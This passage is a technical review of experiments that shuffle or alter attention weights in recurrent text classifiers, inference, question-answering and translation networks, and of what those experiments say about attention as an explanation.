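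### Other predictions from hospital notes

If telltale words explain the diabetes result, other predictions from hospital notes might show the same pattern. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) tested five such predictions in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*. Three used intensive-care records: whether a patient would return within 30 days, whether the patient would die within a year, and which of 25 conditions the patient had. The other two concerned complications after hip and knee operations at Massachusetts General Hospital. The average length of the notes ranged from about 2,600 to 3,900 words.

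Jain and colleagues shuffled the weights of each note 100 times and also searched for adversarial weights. They report that predictions stayed the same "in a significant majority of cases across all architectures". They again give plots but no counts, and their statement covers both shuffled and adversarial weights. Still, it suggests that the diabetes result doesn't extend to hospital notes in general. Perhaps a patient's risk of dying within a year depends on many signs spread through the notes, whereas one sign can be enough to diagnose diabetes.

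The same networks performed much better with an attention layer. Jain and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Adding attention to the LSTM raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.71 for readmission and from 0.66 to 0.79 for complications after knee surgery, with gains of 8 to 12 points on the other tasks. This is compatible with the shuffling results, because an attention layer can help even if its exact weights don't matter. If the LSTM without attention passes on only its final hidden states, as such networks commonly do, it has to carry information across thousands of words. An attention layer avoids this by averaging over the whole note, and the averaging alone may account for some of the gain.

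Jain and colleagues also replaced the learned weights with weights from a much simpler model, a logistic regression fitted to the words in the notes without regard to their order. They based each position's weight on the size of its word's coefficient. When they put these weights into the trained LSTM, the AUC fell by 1 to 5 points on four tasks and rose by 2 points on the knee operations. They note that the new weights often differed considerably from the learned ones. But the new weights also favour informative words, so this is a much milder change than a shuffle. The result shows that the network can work with more than one sensible set of weights, but not how well it would work with arbitrary weights.

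### Encoders that don't mix words

Both papers also tested a simple averaging encoder, which transforms each word's vector separately. The hidden state at "brilliant" therefore contains no information about the neighbouring words. Attention then averages the hidden states as usual.

Jain and Wallace conclude that attention weights behave better with the averaging encoder. Their clearest evidence is the correlation between the weights and the gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word. On the seven classification datasets, the mean correlation was between 0.65 and 0.81 with the averaging encoder and between 0.08 and 0.47 with the bidirectional LSTM. Jain and colleagues found the same contrast on the clinical notes, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.89 for the averaging encoder and 0.24 to 0.49 for the LSTM. Yet they included the averaging encoder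 among the architectures for which most predictions stayed the same when the weights were altered.

The two results are less contradictory than they look, because a high correlation is partly built into the averaging encoder. Each word affects the log-odds L directly through a single term, α_t r_t. Jain and Wallace hold the attention weights fixed when they compute gradients, so the gradient for word t is proportional to α_t. Much the same is true of leaving a word out. With an averaging encoder and one text, deleting word t leaves the other hidden states alone and rescales their weights, so the log-odds change by

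α_t (L − r_t) / (1 − α_t)

The change in the prediction also tends to be larger for words with more weight. A rank correlation compares only orderings, so it can be high even if all these changes are tiny. Shuffling changes the prediction only if the raw scores differ. An averaging encoder whose raw scores are all similar could therefore have weights that agree closely with the gradients and still give nearly the same prediction after every shuffle.

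### What shuffling costs in accuracy

Vashishth and colleagues measured accuracy before and after shuffling on four single-text datasets. They used two recurrent networks. One was a standard network with a single attention layer. The other was the hierarchical network of Yang and colleagues, which applies attention to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

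| Dataset | Network | Accuracy (%) | Drop after shuffling (points) | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Standard | 83.4 | 1.7 | 10% |
| SST | Hierarchical | 83.2 | 1.8 | 11% |
| IMDB | Standard | 90.7 | 5.1 | 55% |
| IMDB | Hierarchical | 89.7 | 5.1 | 50% |
| AG News | Standard | 96.4 | 0.9 | 25% |
| AG News | Hierarchical | 96.1 | 0.7 | 18% |
| Yelp | Standard | 66.7 | 7.8 | 23% |
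| Yelp | Hierarchical | 65.8 | 10.7 | 31% |

The average drop is 4.2 points. Vashishth and colleagues call this a slight decrease and conclude that altering attention in text classification "does not have much effect on the model output". The drop is slight compared with the losses on tasks with two input texts, which were several times larger.

But every drop in the table is more than three times the margin that Vashishth and colleagues give for the unshuffled network's accuracy, so even the loss of 0.7 points on AG News is probably real. On IMDB, shuffling increases the standard network's errors by more than half, from 93 reviews in 1,000 to 144. The average also combines news articles, where shuffling hardly matters, with Yelp reviews, where one network's accuracy falls by more than 10 percentage points.

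The claim that these attention weights are irrelevant to the output seems to fit AG News fairly well and Yelp rather badly. Stating the loss for each dataset would be better than making one claim about text classification.

### How small changes can add up to lost accuracy

Vashishth and colleagues also plotted the median output change for individual texts. For single-text tasks they describe it as considerably small, even when the top word has between 75% and 100% of the attention weight. This seems to conflict with the loss of 5 or 10 points of accuracy in the same networks.

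One reason is that accuracy reflects the minority of shuffles that a median leaves out. Suppose a network classifies 907 of 1,000 film reviews correctly, and 150 of those 907 decisions would flip under 40% of all shuffles. Shuffling the weights once for each review would then make about 60 of the 150 wrong. If it also corrected 9 of the 93 reviews that were wrong before, the number of correct predictions would fall by 51, which is the loss of 5.1 points on IMDB. Yet for every one of the 1,000 reviews, most shuffles would leave the decision unchanged, and the other 757 correct reviews need not change at all.

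Accuracy can also drop when two classes are nearly tied, because even a tiny TVD can then change the predicted class. The 67% accuracy on Yelp suggests that the networks were predicting star ratings, not just whether a review was positive. Neighbouring star ratings are hard to tell apart, so near-ties are probably common, which may be why Yelp has the largest drops in the table.

In the diabetes data, a median over both classes could miss a large effect on the positive class. If shuffling turned every positive prediction negative and barely affected the rest, the median change over all summaries would still be close to zero, since only a fifth of the patients have diabetes. Accuracy would fall by many points, and F1 would fall to zero because the network would no longer identify any diabetic patients.

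The two measures can also disagree in the other direction, because a shuffle can change the probabilities a lot without changing the decision, as in the four-word example. To judge whether the heat map of one review is informative, a reader needs the output changes for that review rather than the network's accuracy on other reviews.

### Replications and later work

Several researchers rebuilt the networks of Jain and Wallace, but they didn't always repeat the shuffling. Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained six of the seven classifiers and came within about 0.02 of the published F1 scores. They excluded the tweets because some were no longer available. Neely and Schouten (2020), in *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*, wrote new code for SST and IMDB. They repeated only the comparison with gradients and left-out words, reasoning that the experiments with altered weights had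 already received enough scrutiny. Their correlations were somewhat lower than the originals.

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, repeated the shuffling, again recording the median TVD. They used ordinary LSTMs on eight single-text datasets: the six in the first table other than AG News, plus Amazon product reviews and Yelp business reviews. They state without qualification in the abstract that a random permutation doesn't affect the predictions, but in the results section they report little change "for several datasets", which is closer to what Jain and Wallace found.

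Mohankumar and colleagues also trained modified LSTMs whose hidden states differ more from one position to the next. Shuffling the attention weights significantly changed these networks' outputs. The modified networks were nearly as accurate as the ordinary ones on most datasets. On IMDB, for example, an LSTM with an extra training objective scored 88.5%, compared with 89.5% for the ordinary LSTM. So two networks can do the same one-text task about equally well even if only one of them depends on where its attention weights fall.

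Most of this evidence dates from 2019 and 2020, but researchers still use such classifiers. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) uses a bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer. Early experiments with transformers had given little hope of finding a single layer or head whose weights would make a plausible explanation.

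## Results on tasks with two input texts and on translation

Shuffling a recurrent network's attention weights usually ruins its accuracy when it answers a question about a passage or compares two sentences. Vashishth and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 28 to 69 percentage points on such tasks, and translation quality fell almost to zero. They attribute the contrast with text classification to how the network computes the weights. Their published equations suggest a simpler cause, which is that the second text reaches the classifier only through the weights, so shuffling them removes the question or the hypothesis from the calculation.

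### Inference and question answering

Vashishth and colleagues used six pair-sequence datasets. SNLI and MultiNLI are natural language inference datasets with three possible labels. In the CNN data, each question is a sentence about a news article, with one name missing from the sentence, and the answer is one of the names in the article. The three bAbI tasks pair short artificial stories with questions such as "Where is Sandra?", which take one, two or three statements from the story to answer.

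They trained two networks on each dataset. The standard one encodes the two texts separately. The other follows a design by Rocktäschel and colleagues, in which the encoder for the second text starts from the final state of the encoder for the first. For natural language inference, both networks attend to the premise. For question answering, they presumably attend to the passage, as Jain and Wallace's networks do, although the paper's notation would put the weights on the question.

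| Dataset | Standard: accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | After shuffling | Rocktäschel: accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 75.7 | 41.0 | 34.7 | 78.1 | 41.7 | 36.4 |
| MultiNLI | 61.1 | 27.6 | 33.5 | 62.4 | 29.2 | 33.2 |
| CNN | 63.4 | 54.8 | 8.6 | 63.6 | 44.9 | 18.7 |
| bAbI, one statement | 96.1 | 67.8 | 28.3 | 98.6 | 68.8 | 29.8 |
| bAbI, two statements | 95.8 | 68.3 | 27.5 | 96.2 | 68.3 | 27.9 |
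| bAbI, three statements | 92.8 | 66.7 | 26.1 | 93.2 | 65.2 | 28.0 |

The average drop for the standard network is 54 points, compared with about 4 on the single-text datasets. On both inference datasets, the networks with shuffled attention got about one pair in three right, which is what guessing would achieve. On bAbI they did somewhat better than the one in six expected from guessing among the six possible places. This may be because they still have the passage and can favour places that occur in it.

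The size of a drop also depends on how well the network did before shuffling. Jain and Wallace reached accuracies of 48% and 62% on the bAbI tasks with two and three statements, and Mohankumar and colleagues reached 40% and 48%. These networks could not lose 65 points, so quoting the bAbI drops as typical of question answering would be a mistake.

Individual predictions changed a lot too. In Vashishth and colleagues' plots, the median output change is much larger for pair-sequence tasks than for single-sequence tasks. Jain and Wallace had also shuffled weights on SNLI, CNN and bAbI. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out in a footnote that it was hard to leave the CNN predictions unchanged when shuffling at random, as one of Jain and Wallace's plots shows.

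Wiegreffe and Pinter call CNN the most open-ended of the tasks, which probably affects the results of shuffling. A film review has two possible labels, and most of its hidden states may favour the same one. CNN articles average 761 words and contain many names. If the largest weight moves from the right name to a random word, that word's hidden state is likely to favour another name or none in particular.

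They also observe that when Jain and Wallace searched for adversarial weights on question-answering data, the weight in their examples moved to another occurrence of the correct word. In "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", for instance, weight could move from one "garden" to the other without changing the answer. Randomly shuffling 761 weights will rarely move the weight to such a position, which a deliberate search can find.

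### Attention as a gate

Vashishth and colleagues explain the difference between the tasks with their Proposition 4.1, which holds that attention over a single text is a gating unit. A gate multiplies a signal by a number that controls how much of it passes. They use the definition

h(X) = f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X))

where X is the input, f transforms it, g computes a gating score from it, σ squashes the score to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies element by element. Single-text attention fits this form if f leaves the hidden states as they are, g is the scoring function v · tanh(W h_t + b), and a softmax takes the place of σ.

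When a task has one input text, that text alone determines the attention scores, so attention acts as a gate. This isn't true of tasks with two input texts or of translation, where the scores also depend on the second text or on the translation so far. "Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks" therefore argues that the weights in single-text tasks aren't really attention and don't reflect the reasoning behind a prediction, which would explain why shuffling them has so little effect.

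The algebra is slightly questionable, because sigmoid gates open and close independently while softmax weights must sum to one, so replacing one with the other is a substantive change. But even if single-text attention is a gate, it doesn't follow that shuffling it is harmless. An LSTM is built from gates that depend on its input and previous state, and there is no reason to expect it to work with their values scrambled. Vashishth and colleagues even attribute the small losses on single-text tasks to "corrupting the existing gating mechanism", so they accept that moving a gate's values around can do damage.

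Some single-text results are also counterexamples. The modified LSTMs of Mohankumar and colleagues and the diabetes classifier have the kind of attention layer the proposition describes, but both are sensitive to shuffling. For the diabetes classifier, this is true at least in positive cases.

The proposition also puts the dividing line in an odd place. The shuffling test deals with one input at a time, and within one input the question never changes. The term W_2 q in the two-text score is then a constant, and the score becomes

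s_t = v · tanh(W_1 h_t + b′), where b′ = W_2 q

This is the single-text formula with a different bias, so for any given question, two-text attention is a gate in the sense of the proposition. The only difference is that the bias changes from one question to the next. Explaining the large drops requires showing why that change matters.

The survey *Attention in Natural Language Processing* (2019) more usefully distinguishes attention with a query from attention without one. Without a query, as in document classification, attention compresses the input, while with a query it produces a representation of the input that depends on the context of the task. In sentiment classification the question is always the same, so training can build evidence for the answer into many hidden states. In question answering, the passage encoder has no access to the question, so its hidden states have to preserve,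 for example, both where John is and where Sandra is, and a later part of the network has to select the location that answers the question.

### How the second text reaches the classifier

In the equations of Vashishth and colleagues, the second text can influence the prediction only through the attention weights. The classifier receives only the context vector, which is a weighted average of hidden states that the encoder computes without the second text. This is an inference from the published equations and doesn't appear in the paper.

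Suppose a tester runs the network on a premise and hypothesis A, but substitutes the attention weights the network computed for the same premise and hypothesis B. The context vector is then the same as for B, and so is the prediction, because the classifier has no other information with which to tell A from B.

A shuffle destroys almost all of that information. It keeps the values of the weights, so the classifier might still get a little information about how concentrated they were, but their placement no longer depends on the second text. The mean of the shuffled log-odds, r̄, does not depend on the query.

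In an invented example, a network reads the passage "John travelled to the kitchen. Sandra travelled to the garden" and chooses between "garden" and "kitchen" as its answer. The hidden state at "garden" has a raw score of 6 in favour of garden, the hidden state at "kitchen" has −6, and those at the other eight words have 0. For "Where is Sandra?", the network puts a weight of 0.91 on "garden" and 0.01 on each of the other nine words. For "Where is John?", it puts 0.91 on "kitchen" and 0.01 on each of the others.

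| Word with weight 0.91 | Log-odds of "garden" | Probability of "garden" |
|---|---|---|
| garden | 5.4 | 0.996 |
| kitchen | −5.4 | 0.004 |
| any of the other eight | 0 | 0.500 |

With the original weights, the network answers both questions correctly and confidently. After a shuffle, the large weight is equally likely to be on any of the ten words, whichever question the user asked. The network then gives "garden" the same range of probabilities for John as for Sandra, so it can't average better than 50% accuracy over the two questions. The median output change is 0.496 for both questions.

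The SNLI results fit this account closely. A network that always predicted the largest of the three classes would score 34.3% on the test pairs in Jain and Wallace's version of the data. The shuffled networks scored 34.7% and 36.4%.

Those figures alone don't show that the hypothesis reaches the classifier only through the weights, since shuffling could also have confused a classifier that did receive the hypothesis. The uniform baseline is a better check because the network can adapt to the fixed weights during training. If the hypothesis can reach the classifier only through the weights, fixing them at 1/T shuts it out, however long the network trains. Vashishth and colleagues trained both of their designs this way, and each scored 33.9% on SNLI.

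A network with any other access to the hypothesis should have scored far higher. Researchers have known since 2018 that a classifier can label about two thirds of SNLI pairs correctly from the hypothesis alone, because the people who wrote the hypotheses left clues, such as using more negations in contradictions. The premise alone doesn't help, because the writers produced one hypothesis of each kind for every premise. A network that sees only the premise should therefore score about 33.9%. Failed training runs could produce the same score, but this seems unlikely for both designs, especially as both also scored about a third on MultiNLI.

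In its original form, the Rocktäschel network combines the weighted premise with the last hidden state of the hypothesis before classifying the pair, so the hypothesis affects the output directly as well as through the attention weights. The chance-level score suggests that the version in this experiment lacked that direct connection.

The equations of Jain and Wallace and of Mohankumar and colleagues also pass only the context vector to the classifier. But neither paper reports a uniform baseline for pairs of texts, and a program can contain connections that the paper's equations leave out. Anyone with a trained network can test for such connections by replacing the second text while keeping the first text and the attention weights fixed. If the output doesn't change at all, the second text affects it only through the weights.

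If the premise's hidden states don't depend on the hypothesis, the 41-point drop on SNLI shows that the network depends on its attention weights, but not that the heat map identifies the premise words that matter. The network has to label the same premise differently for different hypotheses, and it can do this only by moving the average of the hidden states towards those that the classifier associates with the right label. Those states could belong to the words that a hypothesis contradicts, but nothing in the design requires it. The weights might act more like a code that passes the label on to the classifier, and shuffling would destroy a code as thoroughly as a sensible selection of words.

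To separate these possibilities, one could give the classifier the second text directly and then shuffle. Simply attaching q to the context vector in front of a linear output layer would not be enough. The log-odds would become

L = Σ_t α_t r_t + θ_q · q

where θ_q contains the output layer's parameters for q. The second term survives every shuffle, but it depends only on the hypothesis, so it can capture clues such as negations but not a comparison with the premise. Comparing the two texts requires a nonlinear layer that receives both. If shuffling still caused a large drop in a network with such a layer, the loss could not come merely from removing the second text.

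Jain and Wallace deliberately left out "BiAttentive" networks, which attend to the words of each text conditioned on the other. These would be good candidates for the experiment, because shuffling the weights on one text doesn't necessarily remove the other. Vashishth and colleagues didn't test recurrent networks of this kind either.

### Whether the answer depends on the highlighted words

Erasing hidden states gives better evidence about particular words than shuffling weights does, because the remaining weights keep the proportions set by the second text, which therefore retains some influence. Vashishth and colleagues compared erasing the top-weighted state with erasing a random one. The difference in effect was small on single-text tasks, even when the top state had much more weight, but substantial on translation and tasks with two input texts.

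Mohankumar and colleagues erased hidden states in order of attention weight, highest first, until the model's decision changed. In question answering, ordinary LSTMs changed their answer quickly. The researchers found that these networks tend to attend to the answer itself, which is usually a word or phrase in the passage, so they can no longer give the right answer once the states at those words are erased. This is some reason to believe that heat maps in question answering show which words the network relied on, even if the shuffling result has another cause. In paraphrase detection, where the network judges whether two questions mean the same, more states had to be erased before the decision changed. The researchers attribute this to the need to examine the whole sentence.

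Correlations with gradients appear to conflict with the shuffling results, because the weights agree poorly with gradients on some of the tasks where shuffling does the most damage. In the bidirectional LSTMs of Jain and Wallace, the mean rank correlation between weights and gradients was between 0.17 and 0.30 on the four question-answering datasets, lower than on every text classification dataset except 20 Newsgroups.

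The two results can both be right, because a rank correlation over a long text mostly reflects the order of the unimportant words, as in the diabetes data. Mohankumar and colleagues criticise it for this reason and use Pearson's correlation, which depends more on the large weights. For their ordinary LSTMs, Pearson's correlation was 0.58 on CNN and 0.56 on the simplest bAbI task, but only 0.16 on the bAbI task with two statements. The heat maps for the two-statement task are more suspect, and the network was right only 40% of the time on that task.

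### Judgements by annotators

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people to judge the weights. For each of two tasks, IMDB film reviews and bAbI questions, they took 100 samples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights, then mixed all 200 together. Annotators decided whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the model's prediction. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 on IMDB and 0.82 on bAbI. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.)

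The table gives the percentage of samples in each combination of correctness and relevance.

| Task | Weights | Correct, relevant | Correct, not relevant | Wrong, relevant | Wrong, not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | original | 79.5 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| IMDB | shuffled | 9.5 | 74.5 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| bAbI | original | 97 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| bAbI | shuffled | 9.5 | 14.5 | 12.5 | 63.5 |

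Shuffling the attention weights reduced correct predictions from 91% to 84% on IMDB and from 98% to 24% on bAbI. It also reduced the share of samples in which annotators found the highlighted words relevant, by a similar amount on both tasks, from 84% to 12% on IMDB and from 98.5% to 22% on bAbI. The original weights therefore looked about as sensible on the film reviews as on the questions, although the model hardly needed them to make correct predictions on the reviews.

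The 7-point fall on IMDB is uncertain. If the two sets of 100 reviews were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be almost 5 points. However, the fall is close to the 5.1 points that the same researchers measured on the full test set. The 74-point fall on bAbI is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

Shuffling sometimes puts large weights on relevant words by chance. On IMDB this made no visible difference. The network was right in 79% of the shuffled samples whose top words looked relevant (9.5 out of 12) and in 85% of the others (74.5 out of 88). On bAbI it was right in 43% of the samples whose top words looked relevant (9.5 out of 22) and in 19% of the others (14.5 out of 78). These numbers are small, but they suggest that on bAbI it matters which words get the large weights, as well as whether the weights have moved. But the network was still wrong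 in more than half of the bAbI samples whose top words looked relevant. An annotator may judge a person's name relevant when the classifier needs the hidden state at the place name.

Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention reflects the reasoning behind the output in pair-sequence tasks but not in single-sequence tasks. The annotators' judgments can't support the claim about pair-sequence tasks, because they assessed plausibility, not faithfulness. The evidence for faithfulness is the fall in accuracy, much of which could be due to the loss of the question.

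The researchers also use individual reviews to illustrate the idea of a gate. In one, the writer calls a film great and then adds that it is too bad it isn't available on home video. The network gave its highest weights to "great", "too" and "bad", which include words of both sentiments. A gate that lets through any emotional word would do this. But a reader who saw "bad" highlighted in a positive review could easily misjudge its part in the prediction.

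### Translation

Jain and Wallace did not test translation, partly because they had the impression that people seldom use attention to interpret translation models. Vashishth and colleagues tested recurrent English–German networks on the News Commentary dataset and on Multi30k, a dataset of image descriptions. They tried Bahdanau and colleagues' scoring formula and a simpler one by Luong and colleagues, which takes the dot product of the decoder's state and each hidden state.

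With Bahdanau's formula, shuffling reduced the BLEU score on Multi30k from 31.3 to 1.6, a loss of 29.7, and on News Commentary from 12.6 to 0.5, a loss of 12.1. The losses with Luong's formula were almost identical, at 30.1 and 12.2.

Translation is especially vulnerable because the network uses attention again for every word it produces. Let d_t be the decoder's state at step t, y_{t−1} the word it produced one step earlier, and c_t the context vector for the current step. Then

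d_t = f(d_{t−1}, y_{t−1}, c_t)

Suppose the first German word should translate "dog", but a shuffle moves the weight to "grass" and the decoder produces the German for "grass". That wrong word and the altered decoder state then enter the second step. Because the second query comes from the decoder, the network computes unsuitable weights even before the tester shuffles them. After that shuffle, the next word is likely to be even worse. A classifier goes through its attention layer only once, so an error can't spread to later steps.

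BLEU also falls faster than the share of matching words. It takes the geometric mean of the shares of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words that match a reference translation. If we crudely assume that each word matches independently with probability p, the four shares are p, p², p³ and p⁴, and their geometric mean is p^2.5. A BLEU score of 31.3 then corresponds to about 63% of words matching, and a score of 1.6 to about 19%, so a 95% drop in the score reflects a drop of about 70% in the share of matching words. Some of the remaining matches are probably common words and punctuation that appear in almost any German sentence.

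A tester can measure the direct effect of the weights on one word by shuffling them at a single step and keeping the preceding words and decoder state from the original translation. Because no errors carry over from earlier steps, any change in the output distribution at that step comes from the shuffle. Repeating this at every step would also show which words depend most on attention.

*Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) found that attention matters much more for content words than for function words, such as articles and prepositions. When the researchers replaced the trained attention of a German–English network with counterfactual versions, the network could still produce the same word for 68% of function words but only 21% of content words. This makes sense because a decoder can often guess a function word from the words before it,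 but it needs the source sentence to tell whether the next noun is "dog" or "grass".

These figures are compatible with the collapse in BLEU. If half the words in a sentence are function words, about 45% of all words survive. By the same rough formula, that would reduce a BLEU score of 31 to about 4, even if errors did not spread from one step to the next.

*Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* concludes that attention alone can't reliably explain a translation network's decisions. The evidence is strong for function words, because the network could still produce most of them with different attention. It is much weaker for content words, because changing the attention prevented the network from producing nearly four out of five of them.

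## Why predictions may barely change

With a linear output layer, the variance formula implies that shuffling barely changes the log-odds only if the attention weights are almost equal or the raw scores of the hidden states are. Even when the log-odds change, the probability can stay nearly the same, because the sigmoid is almost flat for confident predictions. If the raw scores are similar, a tester has to find out why. The hidden states may be alike, the evidence may occur throughout the text, or the task may be easy enough to solve with a plain average.

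### Nearly flat weights

If every position has almost the same weight, a shuffle only swaps nearly equal numbers. Suppose half the weights in a 100-word text are 0.009 and the other half 0.011. Across shuffles, the log-odds then have a standard deviation 1% as large as that of the raw scores. Even if the raw scores differ widely, with a standard deviation of 5, a typical shuffle moves the log-odds by about 0.05.

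Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, found by accident that their LSTM classifiers with dot-product attention kept exactly the same F1 however they altered the attention weights. This was due to a fault in training: the software's default settings initialized the query with very small values, and the network always ended up with uniform attention. When they initialized the query with larger random values, the network learned to give some positions more weight. Shuffling the weights then lowered F1 by 36.8 points on 20 Newsgroups.

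Some designs can't produce very uneven weights. *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026) presents its attention layer as an aid to interpretability, but its published equations apply the softmax directly to the output of a tanh, without the vector v that lets scores reach any size in the usual formula. Tanh outputs lie between −1 and 1, so no word can get more than e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another. In a 100-word review, the largest possible weight is 7%. A heat map that scales its colours to the largest weight would hide how small that weight is.

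The tester can detect flat weights by comparing the largest weight with 1/T, and the effective number of positions, 1/Σ_t α_t², with T. In the 100-word example, the effective number is 99. To confirm that flatness is why the prediction barely changes, the tester can give all the weight to each position in turn. If the prediction then varies a lot, the hidden states contain different evidence, but the network's own weights are too even for a shuffle to reveal it.

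### A saturated output

An output is saturated when it is so close to 0 or 1 that large changes in the log-odds barely change the probability. In an invented example, a four-word text has attention weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and raw scores of 12, 6, 8 and 8.

| Word with weight 0.7 | Log-odds | Probability | Change in log-odds | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 10.6 | 0.99998 | 0 | 0 |
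| 2 | 7.0 | 0.99909 | 3.6 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 0.99973 | 2.4 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 0.99973 | 2.4 | 0.0003 |

Moving the large weight to the second word cuts the odds of the positive class from about 40,000 to 1 to about 1,100 to 1, yet the probability changes by less than 0.001. If we subtract 8.8 from every raw score, the log-odds change by the same amounts, but they now start at 1.8 and fall as low as −1.8, so the probability falls from 0.858 to as low as 0.142.

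For small changes, the change in probability is roughly the change in log-odds times ŷ(1 − ŷ). That factor is 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.001 for a prediction of 0.999. Two texts with the same median TVD can therefore differ greatly in how much shuffling the weights changed the log-odds.

It is a good idea to report the median absolute change in log-odds (2.4 in the example) next to the median TVD (0.0003). With several classes, the equivalent is the change in the gap between the raw scores of the top class and the runner-up. The tester should read these values from the network before the sigmoid or softmax, because in 32-bit arithmetic a probability with log-odds above about 17 rounds to exactly 1, and the log-odds can't be recovered from it.

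The small TVD in this example is correct, even though the log-odds changed a lot. Someone who uses only the network's decisions has no reason to care whether the odds are 40,000 to 1 or 1,100 to 1. But the small TVD doesn't support the claim that the network ignores where its attention weights fall.

If saturation explains the small changes across a dataset, texts with less certain predictions should have a much larger median TVD but a similar change in log-odds. This comparison is rough because uncertain predictions may come from texts with mixed evidence, whose raw scores already differ more.

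### Hidden states that point the same way

Mohankumar and colleagues argue that shuffling has little effect on ordinary LSTMs because their hidden states are so alike. If all the vectors point in nearly the same direction, every weighted average of them does too, and the output layer receives almost the same input whatever the weights. They measure this with conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean hidden state:

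conicity = (1/T) Σ_t cos(h_t, h̄), where h̄ = (1/T) Σ_t h_t

A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The conicity of ordinary LSTMs ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across the datasets.

Mohankumar and colleagues built their two modified LSTMs to see whether this resemblance matters. Shuffling changes the outputs of both much more. The diversity LSTM keeps the usual architecture but adds λ times the conicity to the training loss, with λ = 0.5 for most datasets, so training penalises hidden states that point in similar directions. The orthogonal LSTM instead changes the architecture, subtracting from each new hidden state its component along the mean of the earlier ones.

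The table gives results for some of the datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary: accuracy (%) | Conicity | Diversity: accuracy (%) | Conicity | Conicity of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8 | 0.68 | 80.0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| IMDB | 89.5 | 0.69 | 88.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Amazon | 93.7 | 0.50 | 92.9 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Diabetes | 92.3 | 0.61 | 92.0 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| SNLI | 78.2 | 0.56 | 77.0 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
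| CNN | 63.1 | 0.45 | 58.2 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Even random vectors have a conicity above zero, because each vector contributes to the mean it is compared with. For T random vectors with many dimensions, conicity is about 1/√T. A conicity of 0.25 is therefore about what random vectors would give for a 19-word sentence, but in a 1,858-word discharge summary it means the vectors are considerably similar.

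The diversity LSTM's accuracy was within about 2.5 percentage points of the ordinary network's on every dataset except CNN, where it was 4.9 points lower, and the bAbI task with three statements, where it was 3.2 points higher. The orthogonal LSTM did worse on some datasets, losing 5 points on diabetes and almost 9 on CNN.

The modified networks' sensitivity to shuffling is better evidence than a correlation between conicity and stability would be, because the researchers deliberately changed the hidden states. It also fits the heat maps. On Yelp, the ordinary LSTM gave 28.6% of its attention to punctuation, which makes up only 11.0% of the tokens, while the diversity LSTM gave punctuation 3.1%. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that the ordinary hidden states may summarise the whole context rather than represent their own words. If so, the state at a full stop could be as useful to the classifier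 as the state at "delicious". A heat map that highlights full stops is therefore a sign that the hidden states may be alike.

### Why conicity is not enough

The effect of shuffling depends on how much the hidden states differ in the direction that the output layer uses, which conicity doesn't measure. For example, if the hidden states are (10, 1) and (10, −1) and the output layer has θ = (0, 6), the conicity is 0.995, but the raw scores are 6 and −6. Moving all the weight from the first state to the second turns a near-certain positive into a near-certain negative. If there are instead 100 orthogonal hidden states, each with a 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere, and every entry of θ is 3, the conicity is only 0.1, but every raw score is 3, so no shuffle can change the prediction.

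Conicity also ignores vector length. Two hidden states that point in the same direction can have raw scores of 1 and 5 if one is five times as long as the other.

Conicity is misleading for the diabetes dataset. Its value of 0.61 is higher than Amazon's, but no text classification dataset is more sensitive to shuffling. Tutek and Šnajder found that every change they made to the weights reduced the F1 on diabetes to zero. A single telltale word can decide the prediction while barely affecting conicity, which here is an average of 1,858 cosines.

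Conicity also doesn't explain why shuffling does so much more damage to tasks with two input texts. The ranges overlap, with conicity between 0.46 and 0.77 on single-sequence tasks and between 0.43 and 0.59 on pair-sequence tasks. SNLI, a pair-sequence task with a conicity of 0.56, has more similar hidden states than the single-sequence tasks Amazon and anaemia. How the second text reaches the classifier is a more convincing explanation.

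Measuring the raw scores directly is better. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, call a word's raw score its polarity score. They analysed how gradient descent changes this score in a simple network with no encoder, where each hidden state is the word's embedding. They assumed balanced data and sorted words by whether they occur in positive texts, in negative texts, or equally in both (neutral words). With suitable settings, training raises the scores of positive words, lowers those of negative words, and leaves those of neutral words near zero.

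In such a network, moving most of the weight from "superb" to "the" should sharply reduce the log-odds. If an LSTM gives "the" almost the same raw score as "superb", this is probably because its encoder has mixed information between the two positions.

### Evidence that is repeated or spread

Raw scores can also be similar because the text repeats the same information many times. Serrano and Smith suggest that a question about sports may contain several sentences that indicate its topic, any one of which is enough to classify it. Moving weight from one of these sentences to another would then not change the decision.

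Repetition in the text is rarely enough by itself to keep predictions nearly unchanged, though. Suppose a 179-word film review contains 20 words that express approval, and one of them has nearly all the attention weight. A random shuffle moves that weight to one of the 20 only 11% of the time. For the median output change to be small, about half of all positions must lead to much the same prediction. The encoder can make this happen by spreading evidence to nearby positions. If each of the 20 words affects the hidden states of the four words on either side, the evidence can reach up to 180 positions, enough to cover the whole review.

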